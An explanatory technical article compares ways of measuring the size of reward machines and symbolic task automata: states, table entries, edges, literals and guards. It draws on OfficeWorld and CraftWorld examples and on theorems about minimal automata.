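# Counting states, transitions or guards: how to measure the size of explicit and symbolic task automata

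## Reward machines, labels and the two ways to write a transition

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that determines when a reinforcement learning agent has earned reward. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to maximize the total. Often the right reward depends on what happened earlier. For example, a robot that arrives at an office should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if it picked up coffee on the way. A reward machine keeps track of that history using a few states. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, argue for showing the machine to the agent, because somebody has to program the reward anyway and an agent that can see the stages of a task can learn it from less experience.

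People commonly write a reward machine either as a table with a separate entry for every possible situation, or as a diagram whose arrows carry logical conditions that each cover many situations. The two forms can describe the same behaviour but differ enormously in size. This matters most when a program learns the machine from examples by choosing the smallest one that fits, because which machine is smallest depends on the form and on what the program counts.

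### Propositions, labels and traces

The usual toy example is OfficeWorld, a grid of 9 by 12 cells in which an agent moves up, down, left and right. Some cells are marked as containing a coffee machine, the mail, an office or a decoration that breaks when the agent steps on it, and four are marked A, B, C and D. At each step, the reward machine receives the truth values of eight atomic propositions, each true when the agent is on one kind of marked cell, but not the agent's coordinates. Three propositions matter for the coffee task: c (the agent is at the coffee machine), o (the agent is at the office) and ∗ (the agent is on a decoration).

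A valuation, or label, assigns true or false to every proposition. The usual shorthand lists only the true ones, so {c} means "at the coffee machine and at nothing else", and {} means an unmarked cell. With k propositions there are 2^k valuations, so OfficeWorld has 256. The designer supplies a labelling function that maps each step in the environment to a label.

A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode, together with its outcome. In a short example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts beside the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and walks two cells down to the office. The labels are {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, and the agent receives a reward of 1, so this is a goal trace. A trace that ends with a broken decoration is a dead-end trace, and one that stops before the agent reaches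 the goal or breaks a decoration is incomplete.

### From automaton to reward machine

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a sequence of letters and either accepts or rejects it. It has a finite alphabet, a finite set of states that includes a start state, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if reading it from the start state ends in one of them. In a task automaton each letter is a whole label, so the alphabet has 2^k letters, not k, which causes most of the problems with size.

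A reward machine is a DFA with an output. In the simple version that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, a transition function maps a state and a label to the next state, and a reward function maps the same pair to a number. Automata theorists call this a Mealy machine. A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot set rewards according to how many times the agent has visited a cell if that number has no upper limit.

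The coffee task needs little of this generality. The agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee to the office and 0 for everything else, and the episode ends at delivery or when a decoration breaks. An accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure are enough to represent this, with a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses this form. The form is close enough to a plain DFA that results about the size of DFAs are directly relevant to it.

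### Guards

An explicit automaton stores the transition function as a table, with one entry for each pair of a state and a valuation. A symbolic automaton stores it as edges from one state to another. Each edge carries a guard, which is a Boolean formula over the propositions, and the machine follows the edge whenever the current label makes the guard true. In guards, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A literal is a proposition or its negation, and a machine's literal count is the total number of times literals occur in its guards.

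The Coffee machine of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues has four states: u0 (no coffee yet), u1 (carrying coffee), accept and reject. The table below lists its edges and how many transition-table entries each one replaces when there are eight propositions.

| From | Guard | To | Literals | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | c ∧ ¬o | u1 | 2 | 64 |
| u0 | c ∧ o | accept | 2 | 64 |
| u0 | ∗ ∧ ¬c | reject | 2 | 64 |
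| u0 | no guard holds | u0 | none | 64 |
| u1 | o | accept | 1 | 128 |
| u1 | ∗ ∧ ¬o | reject | 2 | 64 |
| u1 | no guard holds | u1 | none | 64 |

On the trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, the machine stays in u0 for one step, moves to u1 on {c}, stays there for two steps and reaches accept on {o}.

A guard does not constrain propositions it does not mention, so the guard o holds at the office whether or not there is also mail there. The diagrams in *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) use the opposite convention, which can confuse readers. The text on an edge lists the true propositions, and all others are false. An edge marked o therefore covers one valuation of the eight propositions under that convention, but 128 if o is read as a guard.

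In *Inferring Symbolic Automata*, Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2021) call a symbolic automaton deterministic if, in every state, each letter satisfies the guard of at most one outgoing edge, and complete if each letter satisfies at least one. A machine with both properties has exactly one move for each label in each state, as a DFA does.

Several of the negations in the Coffee machine keep it deterministic. If the guard c ∧ ¬o were just c, the label {c, o} would satisfy two guards at u0, one leading to u1 and the other to accept. Guards that are conjunctions (literals joined by "and") are easy to check for overlap, because two satisfiable conjunctions exclude each other exactly when some proposition appears plain in one and negated in the other. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require such a proposition for every pair of edges that lead from one state to two different states.

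The Coffee machine needs no explicit self-loops to be complete because, by convention, it stays in its current state when no guard holds. Writing out two self-loops, with guards ¬c ∧ ¬∗ and ¬o ∧ ¬∗, would increase its size from 5 edges and 9 literals to 7 edges and 13 literals without changing its behavior. Loops on accept and reject would add two more edges. It therefore helps to check which convention each paper follows before comparing edge counts across papers.

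An "or" can also be written within one guard or split across edges. If a task let the agent move on after finding either coffee or mail, one edge could carry the guard "coffee ∨ mail", or two parallel edges could carry "coffee" and "mail". Fisman and colleagues call a symbolic automaton normalized if it has at most one edge from any state to any other, however complicated the guard, and neat if every guard is a conjunction, with parallel edges allowed. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of conjunctions, converts easily between the two because each conjunction can become its own edge. The Coffee machine is both neat and normalized, so its edge count is 5 either way.

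A condition can be stored as a binary decision diagram (BDD) instead of a formula. A BDD is a shared graph of yes-or-no tests on the propositions, taken in a fixed order and ending in true or false. A multi-terminal BDD (MTBDD) ends in successor states, so a single diagram can hold all of a state's outgoing transitions. Fisman and colleagues note that replacing formulas with BDDs changes the measure of size.

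### Counting the Coffee machine both ways

In symbolic form the Coffee machine has 5 edges and 9 literals. In explicit form each of its two working states needs 256 table entries, one for each valuation of the eight propositions. A guard with two literals leaves six propositions free, so it covers 2^6 = 64 entries. At u0, three such guards and the waiting case cover 64 entries each. At u1, the single-literal guard o covers 128 entries, and a two-literal guard and the waiting case cover 64 each. The two rows have 512 entries in total, or 1,024 if the table also includes rows for accept and reject, where every entry leads back to the same state.

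Now add a ninth proposition that has nothing to do with coffee, such as whether a window is open. Every row doubles, to 512 entries. The guard o now covers 256 of them, and no guard changes by so much as a literal. The same thing happens with each further proposition, relevant or not:

| Propositions (k) | Table entries per state (2^k) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

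At one byte per entry, the transition table for a single state over 30 propositions would take up a gigabyte. This growth is usually called alphabet explosion. Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024) give it in *NeSyA* as the reason not to expand a symbolic automaton into a classical one, because each guard becomes one transition for every valuation that satisfies it, and the number of those transitions can grow exponentially with the number of propositions.

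This also explains why the habit of measuring an automaton only by its number of states works badly for symbolic machines. As Fisman and colleagues point out, textbooks treat the alphabet of a DFA as a fixed constant, so the number of states bounds the size of the rest of the automaton. It doesn't bound the size of a symbolic machine, because the formula on an edge can be arbitrarily long. The guards in the Coffee machine are short because the task's conditions are simple, but a complicated condition can need a long guard.

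The table can be made much smaller because most valuations never occur. In the grid of Toro Icarte and colleagues, each marked cell makes a single proposition true, so the agent can produce only nine labels: {} and the eight that contain one proposition. A table restricted to those labels has only nine columns. The learner in *Learning Reward Machines* lists transitions only for labels that appear in its traces. A table restricted in this way doesn't specify what the machine should do when another label occurs.

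### Many machines fit the same traces

A machine is consistent with a set of traces if it gives the observed outcome on every one of them. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) requires the machine to reproduce the recorded sequence of rewards. For machines with accepting and rejecting states, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call the same idea "valid" and require goal traces to end in an accepting state, dead-end traces in a rejecting state and incomplete traces in neither.

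More than one machine is usually consistent with the observed episodes. Suppose a learner in the nine-label grid had seen every possible episode and had settled on the four states u0, u1, accept and reject. Those episodes would fix at most nine entries in each of the two working rows. The other 247 entries in each row could each lead to any of the four states. That leaves at least 4^494 (about 10^297) different four-state tables consistent with everything the agent could ever observe.

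A learner that counts states cannot choose among these. One that counts edges or literals can, but it may choose the wrong one. Suppose we delete the edge for c ∧ o from the Coffee machine and shorten c ∧ ¬o to c. The result is still deterministic, has 4 edges and 6 literals instead of 5 and 9, and treats all nine labels of the grid as the original does. The two versions behave differently only if the coffee machine and the office share a cell. In that cell, the original gives the reward immediately, while the smaller version moves to u1 and gives the reward only when o is true on a later step. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues meant their machine to cover this case, so the smaller version is wrong on their reading of the task.

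Consistent machines can also differ in their number of states. *Learning Reward Machines* describes a small world in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, out of the agent's sight. Three reward machines for this world all give a reward of 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise. One has four states, which record what the agent knows about where the cookie is, and another has three. The simplest predicts every reward correctly but stores nothing about the past, so it doesn't help an agent that has to recall which room it has already searched. The paper uses this as an argument against learning the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards.

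Even so, learners commonly choose the simplest machine consistent with the traces. Xu and colleagues look for the one with the fewest states and call this an Occam's razor strategy. But "simplest" could just as reasonably mean the fewest table entries, edges or literals, and learners that minimise different counts may return different machines from the same traces.

The choice is harmless if the environment never changes and the traces already cover everything it can do. Xu and colleagues observe that several machines can encode the reward function of one environment, and that these machines disagree only on label sequences the environment does not permit. But training traces rarely cover everything the environment can do. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, the agent keeps a separate set of value estimates for each state of the machine and updates all of them at every step.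 For the states that the machine is not currently in, the reward in the update comes from the learner's current hypothesis, so a transition that no trace has exercised can shape what the agent learns.

The environment may also change, for example if someone rearranges the floor plan or replaces a perfect labelling function with a camera and a classifier. Parac and colleagues stress that real detectors make mistakes, and a mistaken detector can report combinations that never actually occur. The Coffee machine has 192 table entries that give reward, 64 at u0 and 128 at u1. In the nine-label grid, only the entry for {o} at u1 can ever be used. The other 191 follow from how the guards were written, and the proposition ∗ is true in half of the 192. An agent carrying coffee that meets the label {o, ∗} is rewarded for a delivery that breaks a decoration, whereas the version of the task in Toro Icarte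 and colleagues, which uses the guard o ∧ ¬∗, gives no reward. A learner could not have inferred from that grid's traces which version the designer wanted.

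## Theorems on states: why both forms need the same number, and when they do not

A task automaton needs separate states for two histories (sequences of labels so far) only if some continuation (a sequence of labels that might follow) could lead to different outcomes after each. The Myhill-Nerode theorem uses this condition to give the exact number of states a task needs. The number is the same for a table and a symbolic automaton, provided that guards can be any Boolean formula and both machines follow the same rules about rewards, labels and missing edges. Published definitions of reward machines differ on all of those rules.

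### The Myhill-Nerode argument

Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the sequences uw and vw have the same outcome. The continuation can be empty, so equivalent histories themselves have the same outcome. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, prove that the smallest complete deterministic automaton for a language has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories.

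An automaton needs at least one state for each equivalence class of histories. If it reaches the same state after histories u and v, any continuation w takes it through the same states both times, so it accepts both uw and vw or neither. This makes u and v equivalent, so histories from different classes must reach different states.

One state per class is also enough. The automaton has the classes as its states, starts in the class of the empty history, and on letter x moves from the class of u to the class of ux. The choice of u within the class does not matter. If u and v are in the same class, no continuation w can separate ux from vx, because xw would then separate u from v. The accepting states are the classes whose histories belong to the language.

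This version is about acceptance only. It carries over to traces with three possible outcomes (goal, dead end and incomplete), and to rewards if "same outcome" means the same sequence of rewards along w. Four short histories show that the Coffee task needs four states:

| History | Outcome now | Outcome after a further {o} |
|---|---|---|
| {} | incomplete | incomplete |
| {c} | incomplete | goal |
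| {c}, {o} | goal | goal |
| {∗} | dead end | dead end |

No two rows match, so no two of these histories can share a state. The Coffee machine has four states, which is the minimum.

The classes are often easy to count by hand, by listing what the agent might still have to do. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran some of their experiments in CraftWorld, a grid of raw materials and workstations. To make shears, the agent collects iron and wood in either order and then goes to a workbench. It may have collected neither material, only the iron, only the wood or both, or it may have finished, which makes five classes. To make a bed, it needs wood and then a toolshed, plus grass at any point before a final visit to the workbench. The wood-and-toolshed part has three stages, each with or without grass, and the finished task brings the total to seven classes. The paper gives five and seven as the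 sizes of the minimal automata.

### Why the form makes no difference

The argument uses each letter as a single symbol, so it holds whether {c, o} has its own column in a table or satisfies a guard.

Converting machines directly also shows this. We can turn a symbolic automaton into a table by evaluating its guards on every valuation. To go back, we write a guard for each pair of states that lists, joined by "or", all the valuations that lead from one to the other. Neither conversion adds or removes a state, but the second can produce very long guards. In the Coffee machine, 64 table entries lead from u0 to u1. The conversion turns them into 64 conjunctions of eight literals each, or 512 literals, for a condition that c ∧ ¬o expresses in two.

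D'Antoni and Veanes (2014), in *Minimization of Symbolic Automata*, prove the result for symbolic automata in general, including those over infinite alphabets, where an explicit transition table would be infinite. They call a symbolic automaton minimal if it is deterministic, complete and normalized, has no unreachable states or unsatisfiable guards, and has no two states that accept the same continuations. Merging equivalent states always produces such an automaton, with the fewest states possible. Any two minimal automata for the same language match state for state, with logically equivalent guards on corresponding edges. But equivalent guards can differ greatly in length, so the theorem doesn't determine the literal count.

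It follows that if one task needs fewer states than another as a table, it also needs fewer as a symbolic automaton, and by the same margin. When a learner looks for the smallest machine consistent with a set of traces, the minimum number of states is the same in both forms, and so are the behaviours that achieve it. If the learner counts only states, switching from tables to guards changes neither its ranking of behaviours nor the ties between them.

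A limit on guards can make the two forms need different numbers of states, because a table has no counterpart to such a limit. Changing a rule about rewards, labels or missing edges changes the count for tables and symbolic automata alike, so these rules are a problem mainly when someone compares state counts from papers with different definitions.

### Limits on guards

Restricting guards to conjunctions does not increase the number of states needed, as long as a machine can have any number of parallel edges. Fisman and colleagues show that every symbolic automaton has a neat equivalent with the same number of states, but a guard of size l may need up to 2^l edges.

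The state count can rise if there is also a cap on parallel edges, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues include as a setting of their learner. In the task "exactly one of a and b, then c", the agent must reach a step where exactly one of a and b is true, and then a later step where c is true. The machine stays in its current state until the next condition is met. The agent cannot fail this task, so the machines below leave out the reject state.

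If two edges are allowed between a pair of states, the machine has a start state, a middle state and an accepting state. Two edges, with guards a ∧ ¬b and ¬a ∧ b, lead from the start state to the middle state, and one edge, with guard c, leads from the middle state to the accepting state. This gives 3 states, 3 edges and 5 literals.

With only one edge per pair of states, three states are no longer enough, because a single conjunction would have to hold for both {a} and {b}. It couldn't contain a or ¬b, which are false for {b}, nor b or ¬a, which are false for {a}. A conjunction that mentions neither a nor b and holds for {a} also holds for {}, on which the machine must wait. The machine therefore needs two middle states, one for each conjunction, with an edge c from each to acceptance. It now has 4 states, 4 edges and 6 literals. The histories {a} and {b} are still equivalent, since no continuation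 separates them, but they end in different states.

The cap changes the ranking of tasks. "First a, then b, then c" needs four states with or without it. "Exactly one of a and b, then c" needs fewer states by the Myhill-Nerode count, but under the cap it also needs four, and it has more edges (4 against 3) and more literals (6 against 3). Both tasks fit the goal trace {a}, {b}, {c}, so a learner could easily have to choose between them.

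The gap can be much larger than one state, for example when "exactly one of a and b" is replaced with "an odd number of these k propositions". Flipping any one proposition changes whether the condition holds, so each conjunction must mention all k and covers only one combination. There are 2^(k−1) odd combinations, and under a cap of one edge each needs its own middle state. With eight propositions, the machine grows from 3 states to 130. A plain "or" can also add a state, as in "coffee or mail, then the office", which goes from 3 states to 4.

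### Rewards on labels or on pairs of states

Xu and colleagues define the reward as a function of the machine's current state and the label. Parac and colleagues define it as a function of the current state and the next state, so the label affects the reward only by determining the next state. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) also uses pairs of states. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) lets the reward depend on the current state, the label and the next state. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) uses a Moore machine, in which the output depends only on the state the machine has just entered.

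In the Coffee task, suppose that every step after a delivery or a breakage earns 0. The two histories then have the same future rewards, so under the definition of Xu and colleagues they can share a final state. At u1, the label {o} earns 1 and {∗} earns 0, and both lead to that state. The machine has three states. Under the definition of Parac and colleagues, two moves from u1 to the same final state must earn the same reward, so the machine needs separate states for success and failure, four in all.

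The table lists the fewest states needed under each definition for the Coffee task and two smaller tasks. One of the smaller tasks gives a reward of 1 at every step where c is true, and the other gives it only the first time c is true.

| Reward depends on | Definition in | Coffee | Every c | First c only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and label | Xu and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State, label and next state | *Detecting Hidden Triggers* | 3 | 1 | 2 |
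| State and next state | Parac and colleagues; *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| State just entered | *Neural Reward Machines* | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If rewards move from labels to pairs of states, a machine with n states and r different rewards needs at most n × r states, because making the most recent reward part of the state is always enough. However, the uniqueness result does not hold for rewards on pairs of states. After a delivery, the four-state Coffee machine can stay in accept or move to reject on the next label. It gives a reward of 0 from then on in both cases, so two machines with the same number of states can have the same rewards but different edges. The usual way of minimising an automaton, merging states with the same future, would merge accept with reject and get the rewards wrong.

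In practice the two definitions often agree. Xu and colleagues describe a subclass of machines, useful for tasks with sparse rewards, that give a reward of 1 on entering a final state from a different state and 0 otherwise, so the pair of states determines the reward. The Coffee task needs four states in this subclass, even under their definition, because a breakage must not lead to a final state.

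The full reward machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues allows more per state than any of these, because each one has a whole reward function over the environment's own states and actions. One machine state is therefore enough whenever the reward depends only on the latest step in the environment, even if the reward uses details, such as coordinates, that the labels leave out.

### Label sequences the environment cannot produce

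The Myhill-Nerode count covers every continuation, including those that never happen. Ignoring the impossible ones can make a machine smaller, because two histories can then share a state if no possible continuation separates them.

If an episode of the Coffee task stops as soon as the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration, no label follows either event. With rewards on labels, the machine then needs no final state, only u0 and u1. If the coffee machine also stands in the only corridor to the office, and the agent always starts at the other end, the agent must pass the coffee machine to reach the office. One state that gives a reward of 1 whenever o is true is then enough to reward every episode correctly. If we include the version with separate accept and reject states, the smallest machine for coffee delivery can have four, three, two or one states, depending on the assumptions.

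Impossible continuations also mean that histories no longer divide into fixed classes that determine which ones can share a state. For example, a one-way door might shut the agent out of the office for the rest of the episode. A history that passes through the door earns nothing from then on, so it can share a state with either "carrying coffee" or "no coffee yet", even though those two cannot share a state with each other. There may then be several smallest machines, each grouping the histories differently.

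*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) defines a minimal machine relative to the environment. The learner must infer the machine from an optimal agent's behavior without observing rewards, and some of the machine's transitions may never occur in the given environment. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal agents choose each action with the same probability whenever they are in the same place after the same sequence of propositions. A minimal machine has the fewest states of any machine policy-equivalent to it.

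This number can be below the Myhill-Nerode count even if every label sequence is possible. Suppose episodes never end and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. A machine that gives a reward of 0.9 the first time c is true and −0.1 at every later step needs two states. The later penalties cancel the bonus, since 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9. The agent's discounted total is zero whatever it does, so a one-state machine that always gives zero reward leads to the same behaviour. This count is sensible for a learner that sees only behaviour, but a learner that must reproduce the rewards may need more states.

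### One proposition at a time

Shehab and colleagues also use a different alphabet. Their labelling function assigns exactly one proposition to each environment state, and the machine reads that proposition as a letter. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, keep this alphabet but also have the learner infer the labelling function. The machines in *Neural Reward Machines* likewise read one symbol per step. In the paper's main example, a robot patrols a grid of 16 cells, each marked A, B, C or D. A path through three A cells, then a B cell and a C cell, gives the sequence AAABC.

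With k propositions, this alphabet has k letters instead of 2^k, which avoids alphabet explosion. The 2025 paper uses a Boolean satisfiability solver to find its machines, with one variable for each combination of a state, a proposition and a next state. For four states and eight propositions, this encoding has 128 variables, while the same encoding over all valuations would have 4,096.

Replacing valuations with one letter per proposition leaves the state counts unchanged if no two propositions ever hold at once. In CraftWorld every item lies in its own cell, so the alphabet needs only one letter per item and one for an empty cell. In WaterWorld, another domain that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use, twelve moving balls in six colours can overlap, so the agent can touch several colours at once. The task "touch red and green in the same step" needs two states over valuations, one for waiting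 and one for acceptance. With one letter per colour, no letter represents both red and green, so the automaton shrinks to a single state that never accepts.

A designer who wants to keep that task can add a letter for every combination of colours, which brings back all 64 valuations. Alternatively, the designer can write each step as two letters, first "red" or "not red" and then "green" or "not green". This requires a third state to record, halfway through a step, that red was true. An MTBDD makes the same tests in the same way, but inside a transition, where they don't count as states.

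### Missing edges and the hidden sink

Many textbook automata are incomplete, meaning that a run fails if no edge matches the next letter. Straubing and Weil give the example of sequences made up of any number of b's followed by any number of a's. Two states are enough if the automaton has no edge for a b that comes after an a. A complete automaton needs a third state, a non-accepting sink where every sequence with a b after an a ends up.

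D'Antoni and Veanes describe the same step for symbolic automata. They add a sink with a self-loop whose guard is always true, and an edge to it from every state whose guards don't cover all inputs. The guard on that edge is the conjunction of the negations of the state's other guards. They note that it is sometimes convenient to define minimal automata without the sink. For automata that only accept or reject, omitting it removes at most one state, because all histories that can no longer lead to acceptance are equivalent.

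Under the textbook rule, a missing edge means failure, so the Coffee machine does not need its reject state but does need explicit self-loops at u0 and u1. The two loops replace the two edges to reject and use the same number of literals, so the machine still has 5 edges and 9 literals but only 3 states.

Under the stay-put convention of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, by contrast, deleting the reject state would change the task, because an agent could then walk over a decoration and still earn the reward for delivering coffee.

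This choice of rule can change which task a learner prefers. If the machine must be complete, delivering coffee takes three states, and delivering coffee while avoiding decorations takes four. If a missing edge means failure, both tasks take three, so a learner that favors fewer states would no longer prefer the task without decorations to avoid.

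## Theorems on edges and guards: measures that have no single smallest form

A task needs the same number of states whether its automaton is written as an explicit table or with symbolic guards, and the machine with the fewest states is unique except for how its guards are written. Most of a symbolic automaton's size comes from those guards. We can measure it by counting edges, literals or decision diagram nodes, and each count has a smallest value for any task. But machines with differently written guards can share that value, and the machine with the fewest edges may not have the fewest literals. Finding either machine can also take an impractical amount of computation.

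### Three numbers instead of one

Splitting an "or" in a guard across parallel edges shortens the guards but adds edges. Because of this trade-off, Fisman and colleagues measure a symbolic automaton by a triple ⟨n, m, l⟩, where n is the number of states, m is the largest number of edges leaving any one state, and l is the size of the largest guard.

*On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021) defines the size of a guard as the number of atomic formulas plus the number of operators. A negated proposition counts as atomic, so c ∧ ¬o has size 3. A guard with L literals needs L − 1 "and" or "or" operators to join them, so its size is 2L − 1. Ranking single guards by size therefore gives the same order as ranking them by literal count.

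The Coffee machine has four states, at most three edges leaving a state and no guard larger than 3, so its size is ⟨4, 3, 3⟩. Writing out its self-loops makes this ⟨4, 4, 3⟩. If we treat its table over eight propositions as a symbolic automaton with one edge per valuation, the size is ⟨4, 256, 15⟩, because each guard lists all eight propositions.

In some passages, Fisman and colleagues use m for the number of edges in the whole automaton, which would be 5 for the Coffee machine. The difference affects some of their bounds.

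### The cost of neat and normalized form

Fisman and colleagues prove that making an automaton of size ⟨n, m, l⟩ neat gives one of size at most ⟨n, m·2^l, l⟩.

The factor 2^l is larger than necessary. The 2^p valuations of a guard's p propositions can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the last proposition. If the guard holds for one or both members of a pair, a single conjunction covers exactly the valuations where it holds, so 2^(p−1) edges, one per pair, are always enough. A guard of size 15 has at most eight propositions and therefore needs at most 128 edges, whereas 2^15 is 32,768.

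The growth can still be exponential. Suppose there are n pairs of items, and an edge requires the agent to touch at least one item from each pair in the same step:

(a1 ∨ b1) ∧ (a2 ∨ b2) ∧ … ∧ (an ∨ bn)

This guard has 2n literals. There are 2^n valuations with exactly one true proposition in each pair, and no conjunction can cover two of them. A conjunction that did could not mention either proposition of a pair on which the two valuations differ, so it would also hold when both propositions in that pair were false, and the guard fails there. The neat version therefore needs 2^n edges. With four pairs, one edge with 8 literals becomes 16 edges with 64 literals in total. With ten pairs, 20 literals become 10,240.

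The opposite conversion, from neat to normalized, takes little computation. Even so, Fisman and colleagues recommend working with neat automata and normalizing at the end, for example to draw a diagram. Many algorithms repeatedly test whether a guard can be true. For a conjunction, this only requires checking that no proposition appears both plain and negated. For an arbitrary formula, it is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

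### What the standard operations do to the three numbers

Fisman and colleagues give upper bounds for four common operations.

| Operation | States | Edges leaving a state | Largest guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two machines | n1 × n2 | m1 × m2 | "and" of one guard from each machine |
| Complement | n + 1 | m + 1 | negated "or" of up to m guards |
| Determinisation | 2^n | 2^m | "and" of up to n × m guards |
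| Minimisation | n | m | "and" of up to m guards |

The product runs two machines side by side. If we combine the Coffee machine with a copy that delivers mail, with "mail" in place of c, both machines have three edges and a self-loop in their start states, which makes 16 pairs of guards. Four pairs are contradictory, such as c ∧ ¬o with mail ∧ o, which leaves 12 in the product's start state. A product of tables also multiplies the number of states, but each row keeps its 256 entries. A deterministic symbolic product can't have more than 256 satisfiable edges per state either, because each valuation can satisfy only one of them. With enough machines combined, the guards may distinguish almost as many cases as the table.

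To complement a complete automaton, we swap its accepting and non-accepting states, which changes none of the three numbers. If the automaton is incomplete, we first have to add a sink. Fisman and colleagues state that all four operations keep a neat automaton neat, because they build new guards using only "and". For the complement, this holds only if the automaton is already complete, since the guard on an edge to the sink negates the other guards.

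For example, suppose that four parallel edges with guards a1 ∧ b1 to a4 ∧ b4 lead from one state to another, so that the agent moves on when it has both items of some pair. These edges have 8 literals in total. The self-loop for all remaining labels has the guard (¬a1 ∨ ¬b1) ∧ … ∧ (¬a4 ∨ ¬b4), which has the same shape as the earlier example and needs 16 neat edges with 64 literals in total. The stay-put convention of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues omits this self-loop, so the edge count can be 4 instead of 20.

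Determinisation replaces states with sets of states. If each state has at most m outgoing edges, a set of n states can have as many as n × m, so the table's bound of 2^m requires m to be the number of edges in the whole automaton. Determinisation matters less for reward machines, which are normally deterministic.

Minimisation merges equivalent states. Fisman and colleagues allow for longer guards after merging because the edges of merged states can overlap, and one remedy is to split them into smaller, non-overlapping conditions. If the automaton is deterministic and complete, we can avoid this growth by keeping the outgoing edges of one state from each merged group and deleting the others. We can choose any state in the group because equivalent states lead to equivalent states on every label. But one state may have much shorter guards than another, so two programs that both minimise the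 number of states can return automata with different literal counts.

### Two smallest machines for the same behaviour

Fisman and colleagues use an example with three propositions, p1, p2 and p3, to show that the smallest neat automaton is not unique. The guard must hold for the valuations 100, 101 and 111, where the digits give the propositions' truth values in order. No single conjunction covers exactly three valuations, because the number it covers is always a power of two. The first two rows below are their solutions, and the other two show what happens if we relax the rules.

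| Guards | Edges | Literals | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 ∧ ¬p2 and p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p3 | 2 | 5 | none |
| p1 ∧ p3 and p1 ∧ ¬p2 ∧ ¬p3 | 2 | 5 | none |
| p1 ∧ ¬p2 and p1 ∧ p3 | 2 | 4 | on 101 |
| p1 ∧ (¬p2 ∨ p3) | 1 | 3 | none |

The third row is not deterministic under Fisman and colleagues' definition. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues forbid overlap only between edges to different states. Under their rule the third row is deterministic, and it is the only neat solution with two edges and four literals, so there is no tie.

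Other ties remain under both rules. The guard "at least one of a, b and c, but not all three" holds for six valuations. We can write it with the edges a ∧ ¬b, b ∧ ¬c and c ∧ ¬a, or with ¬a ∧ b, ¬b ∧ c and ¬c ∧ a. Both versions have three edges and six literals, and the edges in each version don't overlap. No neat version can be smaller, because every conjunction that implies this guard covers at most two valuations.

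The number of edges can also depend heavily on whether they may overlap. The condition "both items of some pair" takes four edges for four pairs, but these overlap when two pairs are complete. We can remove the overlap by keeping a1 ∧ b1 and counting the second pair only when the first is incomplete, and so on for later pairs. "Incomplete" takes two non-overlapping conjunctions, ¬a1 and a1 ∧ ¬b1, so each pair needs twice as many edges as the one before. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 edges, and a rank argument from linear algebra shows that no smaller set of non-overlapping conjunctions can express the condition.

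The tied machines behave identically on every label, so choosing between them cannot change an agent's rewards. But the ties mean we can't tell whether two learned machines are the same by comparing their guards as text.

### Why intervals are easier

Some symbolic automata read a number at each step, such as a robot's battery level, and have guards that are intervals, such as [a, b), which means "at least a and less than b". For these automata, Fisman and colleagues do find a canonical form, meaning one standard way to write each guard. They call a system of guards monotonic if the letters have an order in which every atomic guard is an interval.

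Joining two intervals with "and" gives one interval or the empty set, and negating an interval gives at most two. Any guard therefore reduces to a list of separate intervals, each as long as possible. For example, [0, 100) ∧ ([50, 150) ∨ [20, 40)) becomes [20, 40) ∨ [50, 100). Each guard has only one such list, apart from the order of the intervals, so sorting the list makes the normalized automaton with the fewest states unique. The neat automaton with the fewest states is also unique if each of these intervals gets its own edge.

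The complexity is also lower. Converting an automaton to neat form is linear in its size, and a state of the product has at most 2(m1 + m2) edges. For two machines with ten edges per state, this bound is 40, while the general bound is 100.

This is impossible with propositions, however we order the valuations. Each of a and ¬a holds for half of the valuations, so if both were intervals, one would be the first half of the order and the other the second half. The same would be true of b and ¬b, but then b would always have the same truth value as a, or always the opposite one.

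### Parity under five measures

Parity shows how far the measures can differ on one guard. A table needs 256 entries for a state that tests whether an odd number of eight propositions are true.

*Separating Circuits* (2021) proves that in DNF each odd combination needs its own conjunction. The symbolic form therefore has 128 edges, half as many as the table has entries, but each edge needs a guard with eight literals, for a total of 1,024. No guard over p propositions needs more than 2^(p−1) edges, and parity reaches that limit.

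A formula that nests "and", "or" and "not" freely can be much shorter. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023) describes the standard construction. The parity of two propositions can be written as (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y), which has four literals. For more propositions, we replace x with the parity of the first half and y with the parity of the second half. Each half appears twice, once plain and once negated. Negation adds no literals because we can move it inward to the propositions. Doubling the number of propositions therefore multiplies the number of literals by four, so the formulas for two, four and eight propositions have 4, 16 and 64 literals.

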